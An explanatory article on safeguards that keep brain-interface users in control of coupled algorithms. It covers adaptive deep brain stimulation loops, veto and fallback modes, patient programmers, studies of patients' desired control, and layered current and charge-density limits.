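# Safeguards that keep a brain-interface user in control of a coupled AI

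## How user, clinician and algorithm share control of a brain interface

A brain interface is a device that records brain activity, stimulates the brain, or does both. Recording interfaces let people with paralysis operate a computer or a robotic arm. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant from the US company Neuralink in January 2024. In *The Merge*, a magazine profile, Vance describes how electrode threads in Arbaugh's motor cortex pick up signals from nearby neurons, and how he moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

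Stimulating interfaces send signals into the brain. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), an established treatment for the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease, an implanted pulse generator sends current to electrodes deep in the brain. Some newer implants, such as Medtronic's Percept, can sense brain activity and stimulate at the same time, so an algorithm can adjust the stimulation in response to that activity without anyone's instruction.

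The term "coupled AI" covers any algorithm that reads a user's brain signals and acts on the user's brain, words or movements. It applies only loosely to stimulators, because most approved adaptive devices follow a fixed rule in which the implant compares a measured number with a threshold that a clinician sets. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) states that the devices now available have no embedded AI. This tutorial has co-authors at Medtronic and Saluda Medical, two stimulator makers, so it also shows how industry engineers think about control. Controllers that learn their behaviour from data rarely run in real time in people. *From Neural Sensing to Stimulation* (Ruiz-Mateos Serrano, Troughton and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the computing load.

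*Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a speech interface in which a neural network converts recordings from 192 channels into probabilities of speech sounds, and a language model then assembles the sentence. A Parkinson's patient with an adaptive stimulator shares control with something closer to a thermostat, but a person using this kind of speech interface already shares control of each sentence with a learned model.

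### Continuous and adaptive stimulation

Engineers call the stimulation a person receives the dose. It consists of the amplitude of the current, its waveform and timing, and the location where it enters the tissue. Under continuous (open-loop) stimulation, the dose stays the same until a person changes it. The clinician chooses the settings and discusses changes with the patient at the next visit. Between visits, the patient can make small adjustments with a patient programmer, a handset or app that controls the implant.

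Parkinson's symptoms rise and fall with physical activity, medication doses and sleep. Patients don't want to adjust their stimulation with a handset through the night, and some bursts of abnormal brain activity last only seconds, too short for a person to react to. Adaptive (closed-loop) stimulation addresses these problems by using an algorithm to change the stimulation dose automatically in response to measured signals.

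Marks and colleagues distinguish continuous from adaptive stimulation by the human's role. In continuous stimulation a human is "in the loop", because a clinician, a nurse or (to a limited extent) the patient makes every change. In adaptive stimulation a human is "on the loop", because people set the starting conditions and monitor the result while the device makes the changes in between.

### One turn of the control loop

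Take Parkinson's disease again. The sensor is the implanted lead, whose contacts pick up the summed electrical activity of the neurons around them, a signal of roughly one microvolt. From this signal the implant calculates beta power, the strength of brain rhythms at about 13 to 30 Hz, which researchers associate with slowness of movement. Beta power is the biomarker here, meaning the measured signal that the algorithm treats as a sign of symptoms or of the effect of stimulation. The device compares it with a target, also called the setpoint. If *b* is the measured beta power and *T* the target, the error is

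*e* = *b* − *T*

and the control rule converts that error into a change of dose. The pulse generator delivers the new current, the brain responds, and the sensor takes its next reading.

Several control rules exist. The earliest adaptive systems used a single threshold, with stimulation going up when beta power was above it and down when beta power was below it. A dual-threshold rule raises stimulation above an upper value, lowers it below a lower one and leaves it alone in between, which cuts down on needless switching. Proportional rules scale the stimulation to the strength of the beta signal. None of these learns anything. Whatever amplitude *A* the rule produces, the device also holds it between the lowest and highest values that the clinician has allowed:

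*A*min ≤ *A* ≤ *A*max

Beta power is a reactive biomarker because stimulation is expected to change it. Other loops also use predictive signals, such as posture or time of day, which help choose the dose even though stimulation will not change them.

The comparison with a home thermostat, which Marks and colleagues use, is helpful up to a point, but a brain stimulator lacks a thermostat's reliable sensor and predictable response. Electrical activity from the heart and normal sleep spindles both overlap with the beta band, and the stimulation pulses can swamp the amplifier meant to measure their effect. More current also does not always bring more relief. In a dose curve modelled on patient data, the reduction in beta power tails off at around 1.75 milliamperes, and in the hippocampus slightly too much stimulation can worsen symptoms instead of suppressing abnormal activity. An algorithm that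 kept raising the current because the biomarker stayed high could therefore cause side effects without any added benefit.

### Who decides what

Control over the dose is spread across four parties, and the shift from continuous to adaptive stimulation changes the role of each.

| | Continuous stimulation | Adaptive stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Fixes the range of doses the device can deliver | Fixes that range, and also which signals and control rules the device offers |
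| Clinician | Chooses the dose, and decides how far the patient may adjust it | Chooses the biomarker, the target, the limits and the fallback mode; checks logs and alerts |
| Algorithm | Has no role | Changes the dose from moment to moment within the clinician's limits |
| Patient | Turns stimulation on or off and adjusts its intensity within a preset range | May switch programs, fine-tune the amplitude or make an emergency stop |

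This table includes two kinds of limits. The device's circuits or locked firmware enforce hard limits, which neither the patient nor the algorithm can exceed. Clinician-set limits are the lowest and highest settings that the patient or the algorithm may use. They are narrower than the hard limits and specific to each patient, and the clinician can change them at the next appointment.

The patient's commands to pause and to stop also need separate definitions, since everyday speech often treats them as the same. Pausing suspends the adaptive algorithm while stimulation continues at a fixed setting. Stopping ends stimulation altogether, for a moment or until someone restarts it. Both are forms of veto, the user's power to refuse or reverse what the algorithm does. The distinction matters to patients whose symptoms return when stimulation ends, because if the handset has only a stop command,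 they can't refuse the algorithm without also giving up the treatment.

Marks and colleagues insist that automation reduces how often the clinical team has to step in but not the team's responsibility. This is right but incomplete, because the human on the loop in their account is mainly the clinician, who enters the rules and is responsible for checking the monitors and logs. The patient has what they call "important but restricted programming capabilities". A stimulator can satisfy every requirement for human oversight and still give its user very little say, so human control and user control have to be judged separately.

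Oversight tends to weaken once a control loop runs well. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists four hazards of automatic control: complacency, loss of situational awareness (no longer knowing what state the device is in), automation bias (trusting the machine over contrary evidence) and the decay of manual skill. The usual defence is for the operator to have an accurate mental model of how the system behaves. Clinicians can build one from training and live signal traces, while patients mostly have to rely on how they feel.

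### When the loop hands back control

An adaptive device needs rules for when its algorithm may run. Entrance criteria are the conditions that must hold before automatic control begins, such as a battery charge above a set level. Exit criteria are the conditions that end it, such as a sensor reading that makes it unclear whether the stimulation is still appropriate. Once the exit criteria are met, the device enters its fallback mode, a predefined state for when automatic control can no longer be trusted.

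For a Parkinson's stimulator, the natural fallback is continuous stimulation at a setting already known to be safe and useful. In other devices, the fallback may be no stimulation or a return to manual control. The device stays in fallback until the fault has cleared and the entrance criteria are met again. A patient or doctor can sometimes trigger fallback deliberately, for instance before a scan.

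Spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain measure how strongly nerve fibres respond to each pulse and use that measurement to adjust the current. If outside interference corrupts the measurement, the device can revert to a fixed current, but the designer has to choose which one. The last good value is an option, but it may suit only the posture the patient was in a minute ago. The designer must also decide how long the signal has to stay clean before automatic adjustment restarts, which target it should resume, and how to tell the user that the device is now in manual mode.

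Fallback modes are limited because they depend on the device detecting its own failure. The device can easily recognise a broken wire or a saturated amplifier, but a contaminated signal that stays within the normal range is much harder to detect, and the loop may keep using it as if it were valid.

Learned models would make that problem worse, since their accuracy can decline without any component breaking. For future devices, Marks and colleagues recommend keeping the AI in a separate software layer from the stimulation bounds, alarms and fallback modes. A drop in the model's accuracy should then trigger an alert, human review or a return to a validated mode. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* also proposes that clinicians be able to restore any earlier validated version of a model. Neither source tests these design recommendations in patients.

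### Five safeguards and the failures they address

Designers and ethicists have proposed many protections for users of these devices. Five recur often enough, in working hardware or in serious proposals, to deserve separate study:

- Veto and pause controls let the user refuse or reverse what the algorithm does, in case it keeps acting in a way the user objects to.
- Limits on stimulation cap the dose, so that neither a misled algorithm nor a mistaken button press can deliver a harmful one.
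- Open-loop defaults and fallbacks put the device into a fixed, familiar state when the signal that drives the loop has become unreliable.
- With on-device processing, the computation stays in the implant or in a unit close to the body; a lost wireless link then cannot disable the loop, and less brain data travels to where others could collect it.
- Auditable logs, meaning records of what the device sensed, decided and delivered that the user can obtain, read and check, address errors that would otherwise go unnoticed and disputes that nobody could settle.

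These protections can conflict with one another and with performance, as on-device processing shows. Marks, Piper and colleagues write in *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems* that calculations inside an implant must be compact, such as a threshold test or a simple linear classifier. Deep learning would require streaming the data to another device, which would slow the response and need a connection that never drops. For now, keeping the computation in the implant therefore favours simple rules over learned models.

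### Where the idea of a veto came from

The proposal for a veto grew out of work on robotic hands. In 2016 Surjo Soekadar and colleagues described a brain-controlled hand that let paralysed people grasp a cup or sign a document. The wearer could override the hand with a deliberate eye movement. Clausen, Fetz and colleagues (2017), including Soekadar, turned this feature into a general principle in *Science*, writing that "any semiautonomous system should include a form of veto control".

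Clausen and colleagues base their argument on responsibility. When software completes part of a movement, it is hard to tell whether the person or the machine was responsible for it. A veto lets the person make the final decision and gives a court something to examine. However, a user who could have stopped the hand and did not might be liable for an injury, much like a driver who fails to brake. Clausen and colleagues accept that all of this depends on how reliable the veto signal is. A veto based on eye movement is no use to someone with complete locked-in syndrome, who cannot move even their eyes.

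The same article makes an early case for keeping logs. A device that continuously recorded its own operation could help to distinguish malfunction from misuse. It would also put the user under permanent surveillance, which the article describes as an invasion of privacy and arguably discriminatory, since nobody keeps such records on people without an interface.

A few months later, Yuste, Goering and Agüera y Arcas (2017), in *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, approached the problem through the question of identity. They imagine a paralysed man who is annoyed with his research team and whose robotic hand then crushes a cup and hurts an assistant. He apologises for a malfunction but wonders whether his annoyance played a part. They argue that machine learning could make such doubts common if an "auto-complete" function turned intentions into actions faster than people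 could recognise the actions as their own. To protect agency, they mainly propose legal measures, including new rights in international treaties and a convention on prohibited uses. Their privacy proposals are more technical and include limits on the centralised processing of neural data.

Both articles are opinion pieces, and the eye-movement override is the only veto Clausen and colleagues cite that has been built. It is also a rather favourable case, because the wearer of a robotic hand can watch it move and object. A person receiving stimulation may have nothing to watch, and the stimulation acts on the same brain that would have to veto it. Yuste and colleagues report that a man who had used a stimulator for depression for seven years began to wonder whether his behaviour towards others came from the device, his illness or himself.

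### Plans to connect brains to AI

Some of the strongest advocates of linking brains to AI have also asked who would be in control. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in a 2017 essay quoted by R&D World that humans and machines had already begun to merge. "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when", he wrote. Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink, has predicted that superintelligence "will hack your limbic system", the part of the brain involved in emotion and memory, according to Shaikh in *Elon Musk Wants Neuralink to Tackle Neck and Back Pain*. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes an expectation in Silicon Valley that AI will become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. If that proves right, users may have little power to negotiate the controls they get.

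The systems that companies have announced are still some way from an AI that writes to the brain. Neuralink's most direct link to AI so far records brain activity. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) describes a prototype that engineers tested at the home of a trial participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The user silently addresses the system and states a task, and the AI agent Grok then takes over the computer's operating system to carry it out. Neuralink is also developing Blindsight, a device intended to restore vision by writing to the brain. The company plans to put implants in healthy people by 2030, in part so that they can talk to chatbots, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*.

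Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded and which emerged in January 2026 with $252 million in funding, has stated its aim more openly. Its launch post, quoted in Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), describes interfaces that would "integrate with advanced A.I." and "transmit and receive information" by means such as ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue. The company expects the work to take decades. OpenAI, an investor, foresees AI operating systems that interpret a user's intent and adapt to the individual, working from limited and noisy signals. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the purpose as maximising "human ability, agency, and experience", but mentions no veto, limit on stimulation or record that a user could inspect. A funding announcement may be too early for such detail.

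## The patient programmer: adjusting stimulation within a clinician's limits

The patient programmer is the only direct way for a person on continuous stimulation to change the dose between clinic visits. For Medtronic's Percept implants, it consists of a Samsung handset with an app, plus a small communicator that relays commands to the implant. Medtronic's quick guide, *DBS therapy patient programmer Model TH91 for Percept™ neurostimulators* (2023), instructs patients to keep the communicator within a metre of the implant while they connect. Neither device has to be on for the treatment to work, because the implant delivers its stored settings by itself.

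### What the patient can change

The app's home screen has an off button, which stops stimulation after the patient confirms in a pop-up message. Turning stimulation back on restores the previous settings. Patients may be able to switch between groups, Medtronic's name for therapy options that the clinician has stored. Within a group, up and down arrows change the amplitude separately for the left and right sides of the body. An arrow turns grey when the patient can go no further in that direction, and a revert button restores the clinician's settings for the group.

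The clinician controls the remaining settings. Only the clinician's programmer can be used to set the rate and width of the pulses or choose which contacts on the lead carry current. A patient can change these only by switching to a group in which the clinician has already changed them. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), which presents the evidence for approving adaptive stimulation on Medtronic's Percept, describes the patient's device as a way to maintain therapy "within parameters configured by the clinician". St. Jude Medical, a manufacturer that Abbott later bought, similarly described its own app as helping patients manage "prescribed stimulation programs".

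Clinicians can choose whether to provide groups and arrows. According to Medtronic's *Percept™ PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook*, the clinician decides whether a patient can adjust the amplitude. One patient may therefore have several groups and a usable range, while another with the same implant has little more than the off button. Clinicians can also link event recording to the stimulation cycle. When they do, tapping "Took Medication" may alter the treatment, even though it looks like a diary entry.

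The off button depends on working equipment, so it suits a planned stop better than an urgent one. The patient may have to hold the communicator over the implant for the command to get through, and a communicator with an empty battery cannot send it. Someone who loses either device has to phone a helpline that Medtronic staffs on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Central Time.

### A worked example

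The numbers in this example are invented. A clinician sets up one group for a woman with Parkinson's disease, with a default amplitude of 2.5 milliamperes (mA), a patient range of 2.1 to 2.9 mA and a step of 0.1 mA. If *A* is the present amplitude and *s* the step, each press of an arrow asks for a new amplitude

*A*new = *A* + *s*  or  *A*new = *A* − *s*

and the device accepts the request only if *A*new lies within her range. Otherwise the amplitude stays where it is. One afternoon she makes the following requests, in order.

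| Request | Starting amplitude | Amplitude she wants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, two presses | 2.5 mA | 2.7 mA | Accepted |
| Up, three presses | 2.7 mA | 3.0 mA | Two presses accepted, the third refused; amplitude stays at 2.9 mA and the up arrow is grey |
| Revert | 2.9 mA | 2.5 mA | Accepted |
| Down, five presses | 2.5 mA | 2.0 mA | Four presses accepted, the fifth refused; amplitude stays at 2.1 mA and the down arrow is grey |
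| Wider pulses | 2.1 mA | 2.1 mA | The app has no such command |
| Off | 2.1 mA | 0 mA | Accepted after she confirms |

She can choose zero or any of nine amplitudes, the lowest of which is 2.1 mA. Oddly, she can refuse the treatment completely but can't cut it by a fifth. If the current slurred her speech even at 2.1 mA, she would have to stop, switch to another group if she had one, or put up with the slurring until the clinic could see her. A clinician who foresaw the problem could store a second group with a lower range. The limit blocks 2.0 mA whether her reason for wanting it is good or bad, so its value depends on how well the clinician guessed, at the last visit, what she would need before the next one.

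### Why stopping is not harmless

Beside the instructions for the off button, Medtronic warns patients to talk to their clinician before turning stimulation off, because their symptoms might return, and for some people this can cause "a serious medical emergency". The labelling at the end of Medtronic's *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS (aDBS) ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview* advises against stopping stimulation abruptly because symptoms may come back, in some cases more intensely than before the implant, which the company calls a "rebound" effect.

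The danger of losing stimulation varies with the disease. In dystonia, which causes sustained involuntary muscle contractions, a sudden loss can lead to status dystonicus, a life-threatening worsening that needs immediate treatment. In epilepsy, Medtronic warns of more frequent or more severe seizures, new seizure types and status epilepticus, a seizure that does not end by itself. The company gives no figures for how often any of this happens, and manufacturers have legal reasons to list rare events. The warnings are good evidence that stopping stimulation can do harm, but patients can't use them to estimate their own risk.

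Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease before and after surgery. At the researchers' centre, few patients regularly switched off their stimulator or were advised to, since most would feel their symptoms constantly without it. Some people with essential tremor, by contrast, switch off to save the battery. The off button is therefore much harder for some users to use as a veto than for others. Continuous stimulation has no algorithm to pause, so the patient can only change the setting or stop.

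Stimulation can also stop unintentionally. Theft detectors and security scanners may switch a stimulator on or off, and batteries run down. Kaiser, Kryspin-Exner and colleagues (2012), in *Usability of therapy controllers in elderly patients with deep brain stimulation*, studied 41 patients with an older Medtronic controller. A flashing light during a battery check meant they had roughly a month to have the implant replaced. Nearly half checked only every two months or less often, so they risked losing the therapy without warning.

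These hazards help explain a restriction on who may have an implant. The FDA document lists a contraindication, or reason not to implant, for patients who cannot operate the patient device properly and lack the necessary assistance. The same applies to the charging system if the implant is rechargeable. Labelling from Boston Scientific, another manufacturer, has an entry headed "Patient Incapability" for people who cannot operate the company's remote control.

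A surgical team can check this condition before the operation, but many patients develop cognitive impairment as Parkinson's disease progresses. In the study by Kaiser and colleagues, more than 90% of the patients had no help with the device from a caregiver. A patient can meet the condition at surgery, lose the ability years later and have nobody to take over.

### Self-adjustment at home

Most patients seldom change their settings. Of the 41 patients Kaiser and colleagues asked, 22 said they changed their stimulation less than once every four to six months, and only three said they did so daily. Whitney, Karl and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Use of the DBS Patient Programmer*, found a similar pattern in a preliminary survey of 17 patients in Chicago. About three-quarters used the programmer once a month or less, and 17.7% never used it. The most common use was checking the battery,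 and 41.2% changed groups.

The two studies suggest different reasons for low use. Kaiser and colleagues think patients would adjust their settings more often if they felt more confident with the controller. In the Chicago survey, though, 70.6% of the 17 respondents were already somewhat or very comfortable with the basic features, and about a third wanted or needed no further teaching. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but low use may mean that many patients are content with their current settings.

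Kaiser and colleagues also tested how well patients could operate the controller. They gave each person nine tasks on a dummy implant, such as switching it on, checking its battery and raising the stimulation by 0.1 volts. One group first watched a 12-minute video made for older users. That group averaged 1.65 errors, while the group without the video averaged 4.14. The researchers corrected everyone's mistakes during the test, yet six months later the averages were 0.89 and 4.58, so correction alone had not reduced the errors. Most of the patients had lived with their implants for years, and the study excluded people with dementia.

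Some of the errors concerned the limits. The old controller had no display, so patients had to count their steps from memory. It beeped once for each step and three times when the patient reached the upper or lower limit, at high frequencies that older people often hear poorly. Patients without the video had more trouble explaining the triple beep, which means that some long-standing users did not know it meant they had reached a limit. The on and off keys were close together and the same shade of blue, which Kaiser and colleagues thought could confuse patients. The newer handset has a screen, shows a grey arrow at the limit and displays a confirmation message before it turns stimulation off. These features address the faults that Kaiser and colleagues identified, but their error counts don't measure how well older patients manage with the newer handset.

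Finding a good setting is harder than operating the controls. *Self-adjustment of deep brain stimulation delays optimization in Parkinson's disease* (2021) describes a single-centre randomised trial in which 30 patients used either the advanced functions of their programmer or only its simple mode after surgery. Optimising the stimulation took an average of 142.1 days for patients with the advanced functions and 88.5 days for those in simple mode. The advanced group also had about twice as many side effects (5.4 against 2.6).

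Results varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 67.4 days in the advanced group and 33.1 in the simple group, so some patients with the advanced functions probably did as well as those without. The trial also examined the initial search for settings, when nobody yet knows what works. It therefore offers little evidence against small corrections made later, within a range that a clinician has already found safe.

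Results in dystonia were more favourable. *Patient-adjusted deep-brain stimulation programming is time saving in dystonia patients* (2019) compared 102 patients at one centre, some of whom could switch between stored groups at home, alone or with a caregiver. These patients improved as much as the others, and the approach saved time, according to the title. However, the comparison was retrospective, so clinicians may have given the extra control to the patients most likely to handle it well. The disease may also matter, because dystonia often responds to a new setting over days or weeks, which gives a patient at home time to judge it. A Parkinson's patient who feels better an hour after changing the setting may be feeling the effect of their last dose of medication.

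Clinicians can also spare patients the journey to a clinic by adjusting their settings remotely. *Accelerated symptom improvement in Parkinson’s disease via remote internet-based optimization* reports a randomised trial with 96 patients, half of whom could have their settings adjusted over the internet as well as in person. Access to remote adjustment shortened the time until patients noticed an improvement. Patients knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings, and the outcome differs from the one in the self-adjustment trial. Still, the two trials together suggest that self-adjustment is slowed by patients' lack of the clinician's knowledge of which change to try next, rather than by distance from the clinic.

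### How much control patients want

Merner and colleagues expected that patients would want more control over the stimulator after living with it. They approached 59 consecutive patients at a large academic hospital, which guards against hearing only from those with strong views, and 52 agreed to take part. They interviewed each one for about an hour before surgery and again three and six months afterwards. Patients rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to control the programming of their device. On a second scale, they rated how much control they had over their lives, with zero described as similar to being in a coma.

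Contrary to the first expectation, desired control over stimulation fell significantly, while perceived control over life rose. The two changes were correlated at *r* = −0.31, so patients whose sense of control over life grew more tended to lose more of their desire to control the device. The relationship is modest, with one change accounting for roughly a tenth of the variation in the other (*r*² ≈ 0.10).

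Merner and colleagues coded interviews with 39 patients at all three points, and many patients expressed more than one view in the same interview.

| What the patient wanted | Before surgery | 3 months after | 6 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary control, including the settings | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Control shared with the clinical team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| No control beyond on and off | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

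Those who wanted primary control said that their bodies were their own, that their symptoms fluctuated, and that they would need fewer trips for programming. Remote adjustment by a clinician could also reduce trips without giving the patient any control. Those who wanted no control trusted the team, feared harming themselves or breaking the device, or were satisfied with how it worked. One said of the programmer, "I want no control because she does it and that's working great".

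The wish for primary control held steady for three months and then dropped. In the self-adjustment trial, patients in simple mode needed about three months to reach good settings, so the drop may have come once the settings stopped causing trouble. Merner and colleagues found no link between the change in desired control and improvement in motor scores, but they took the post-operative motor score only a month after surgery. If satisfaction caused the drop, the wish for control could return when symptoms progress or a battery needs replacing. Merner and colleagues raise both possibilities and call their follow-up relatively brief.

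### Wanting less control and needing less

For routine programming, it is reasonable to conclude that patients need less control than ethicists suppose. Most patients rarely use the controls they have, those who searched for their own settings in the Parkinson's trial did worse, and the wish for control fades as life improves. Merner and colleagues also cite earlier focus groups and interviews by Klein and colleagues, in which most people with experimental stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder did not want sole or primary control of the settings. Handing a technical job to someone who does it better can leave a person freer, and Merner and colleagues connect their results with relational autonomy, the view that people can govern their lives through relationships they trust.

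The results do not extend to the veto, because Merner and colleagues asked about programming, and their "no control" category still included the power to switch the device on and off. Nobody in the study gave up that power or had to consider doing so. Before surgery, several patients described an on/off switch as no control, but by the end of the study they felt that the same switch gave them primary control. The apparent change in what patients wanted may therefore partly be a change in what they meant by "control".

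How often patients use a control is a poor guide to whether they need it. A patient who leaves the amplitude alone for five months may badly need to lower it in the sixth, when a change in medication makes the usual stimulation too strong. The battery check is the clearest case, since the patients who seldom used it were the ones at risk of losing their therapy.

The patients gave control to members of the team, who made each change to their settings, usually after asking how they felt. One patient described this as a partnership in which the programmer "knows the technology, but she doesn't know how I feel". An adaptive stimulator changes the dose without asking, usually by a threshold rule, so a patient's trust in a nurse isn't evidence that they would trust that rule.

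For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 people, nearly all of them involved in such trials. Concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation came up in 57% of the interviews, including those with people who thought patients could have too much control. Some would restrict patients with electrodes in the brain's reward system, who might ask for settings that distort their judgement. Others wanted limits on the clinician, and one suggested that doctors should need the patient's permission each time they access the device. More interviewees mentioned data privacy (91%) and safety (83%).

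The researchers' concern is compatible with the patients' growing willingness to leave programming to others, because the researchers were talking about automatic changes that a patient may not notice. None of Merner and colleagues' patients had experienced such changes. One researcher proposed that the device alert the patient before it lowers the stimulation and let the patient override the change. A patient could want that override without wanting to choose a pulse width.

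Averages are also a poor basis for setting any one person's limits. Six months after surgery, 12 of the 39 patients still said they wanted primary control. The sample was three-quarters male and mostly white, and all but one patient had electrodes in the same brain region, so other groups may differ. Muñoz and colleagues recommend that, early in the consent process, clinicians and patients discuss when each of them may intervene. Preferences in Merner and colleagues' study changed within six months, so a clinic that held this discussion only before surgery would be relying on preferences that many patients no longer expressed.

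## Limits on current and charge in a brain stimulator

When a clinician sets a patient's range, other limits already apply to the implant. According to Marks and colleagues, a stimulator's hardware, its intended use, and safety standards all restrict the doses it offers. The best-known standard concerns charge density, the amount of charge that each square centimetre of an electrode delivers in one pulse. Marks and colleagues also caution that not every dose a device can produce is advisable, since some are painful.

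The limits form four layers, which differ in who can change them.

| Layer | What it bounds | Who can change it | Could a software update change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Highest voltage and current; steady current through the electrode | The maker, by building a different implant | No |
| Locked firmware | The settings the implant accepts and the functions it runs | The maker, subject to the regulator | Yes |
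| Programmer warning or block | Charge density at each contact | The maker; in some versions the clinician can override it | Yes |
| Clinician-set limits | The range open to the patient or the algorithm | The clinician, at a programming session | Yes, if the update changes how the device stores or applies them |

### Circuits and firmware

An implant's power supply determines the highest voltage and current it can produce. *Selection of stimulus parameters for deep brain stimulation* (Kuncel and Grill, 2004) reports that two older Medtronic models offered 0 to 10.5 volts. An extra circuit doubled the battery voltage for settings above 3.6 volts, and another tripled it above 7.3 volts. Clinicians generally avoided using either circuit because both drained the battery. Current-controlled implants have limits in milliamperes instead. The FDA document on Medtronic's Percept gives 25.5 mA as the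 highest limit a clinician can select for adaptive stimulation, and Boston Scientific's *Vercise™ DBS Programming Manual* gives a maximum of 20 mA.

Circuits also have to prevent charge from building up. A stimulation pulse normally has two phases. The first pushes charge into the tissue and the second draws the same amount back out, which engineers call charge balancing. If the phases don't cancel, the voltage at the electrode can climb until it drives irreversible chemical reactions. *Electrochemical and electrophysiological considerations for clinical high channel count neural interfaces* explains that the first of these is usually the splitting of water. Kuncel and Grill note that balanced pulses make both electrode corrosion and tissue damage less likely.

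A blocking capacitor adds a physical safeguard that no software update can remove. Placed in series with the electrode, it passes brief pulses but stops a steady current, so a switch stuck in the "on" position cannot keep pushing charge in one direction. It does not reduce an ordinary dose, because every therapeutic pulse passes through it.

Locked firmware, the program inside the implant, also sets a hard limit, but the maker can change it. Medtronic built adaptive stimulation into its Percept implants but left it disabled. The FDA's 2025 approval allowed the company to enable it without physical changes, including in implants that patients already had. An update could in principle raise or lower a current ceiling in the same way, within what the circuit can deliver, so how well a firmware limit protects the user depends on the process that governs updates.

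### Warnings that a clinician can override

The third layer is a warning in the clinician's tablet app. Medtronic's *A610 Clinician Programmer Application for Deep Brain Stimulation Clinician Programming Guide* (2020), written for the company's Activa implants, states that tissue damage may occur above 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre per phase (µC/cm²) and that the system can exceed this level. If a setting crosses the threshold, the app warns the clinician, who can continue by ticking a box and tapping OK. The app then shows the value in orange.

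Boston Scientific's documents differ on what happens at the threshold. One page of the *Vercise™ DBS Programming Manual* describes a caution that ends "Continue programming at your discretion", but the *Vercise™ Deep Brain Stimulation Systems Information for Prescribers* states that the software will prevent programming above the safe limit. The two documents may describe different software versions. If so, a new version changed the software's response from a warning to a block, or the reverse, with no change to the electrode.

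A clinician may have a reason to continue past a warning, such as during a brief test. But Medtronic cautions that high amplitudes and wide pulses may indicate a fault in the system or a poorly placed lead. In that case, raising the current compensates for a problem that the clinician should find and correct.

The innermost limits are the ones the clinician sets. On Activa implants, the clinician can let the patient adjust only one of three settings (amplitude, pulse width or pulse rate). Medtronic's software calculates charge density from the upper end of the patient's range, so its charge-density warning covers the strongest dose the patient could select at home. Boston Scientific's software gives a similar warning when the clinician saves a program that could let the patient exceed the threshold with the remote control.

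### How to calculate charge density

The charge in one phase of a pulse, *Q*, is the current multiplied by the pulse width:

*Q* = *I* × *PW*

Charge density, *D*, is that charge divided by the area of the contact, *A*:

*D* = *Q* / *A*

Kuncel and Grill describe a cylindrical contact 1.26 mm in diameter and 1.5 mm long. Its side has an area of π × 1.26 × 1.5, or about 5.9 mm², which rounds to the 0.06 cm² they use. Boston Scientific's *Vercise™ Neural Navigator Programming Manual* also gives 6 mm² for its standard contacts.

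A current of 3 mA for 60 microseconds (µs) delivers 0.18 µC. Spread over 0.06 cm², that charge has a density of 3 µC/cm², a tenth of the warning level. The table compares this dose with two doses at Percept's highest selectable current. Its last column gives log *D* + log *Q*, which the next part of the section explains.

| Current | Pulse width | Charge per phase | Charge density | log *D* + log *Q* |
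|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mA | 60 µs | 0.18 µC | 3.0 µC/cm² | −0.27 |
| 25.5 mA | 60 µs | 1.53 µC | 25.5 µC/cm² | 1.59 |
| 25.5 mA | 90 µs | 2.30 µC | 38.3 µC/cm² | 1.94 |

With 60 µs pulses, even the highest current stays below the 30 µC/cm² limit. The same current exceeds that limit if the pulse lasts longer than about 71 µs. With the 450 µs pulses that Medtronic's older implants could produce, 4 mA is enough to reach it. Limiting current alone therefore does not guarantee that charge density stays within the limit.

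The average charge density in clinical treatment is roughly a quarter of the warning level. *Acute unilateral DBS of the basolateral amygdala does not affect motricity*, a study in rats, cites clinical averages of 7.2 µC/cm² for Parkinson's disease and 8.3 µC/cm² for essential tremor.

The sum is less certain for an implant that controls voltage, because the current then depends on the electrical impedance, *Z*, of the electrode and tissue:

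*I* = *V* / *Z*

Kuncel and Grill assume a cautious impedance of 500 ohms, which means the voltage multiplied by the pulse width must stay below 900 volt-microseconds. Of the older implants' 25,480 combinations of voltage, pulse width and rate, 12,964 satisfy this rule. A manual page headed *DBS Amplitude and Pulse Width Limits* shows the effect of the assumption at a setting of 6.1 volts and 210 µs. The charge density is about 43 µC/cm² at 500 ohms, well inside the warning area, but only about 16 µC/cm² at 1,348 ohms, the average from clinical studies. Medtronic's Activa software uses 500 ohms by default and switches to the measured value if the clinician has run an impedance test at 3 volts in the same session.

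### Where the 30 µC/cm² limit comes from

The most widely used rule for predicting tissue damage is an equation that Robert Shannon published in 1992:

log *D* = *k* − log *Q*

The logarithms are to base 10, with *D* in µC/cm² and *Q* in µC per phase. Shannon plotted earlier experiments by charge and charge density, marked which ones had damaged tissue, and drew a straight line between the damaging and harmless results. The constant *k* sets the height of that line, so a larger *k* permits more stimulation. It is fitted to the data and has no deeper physical meaning.

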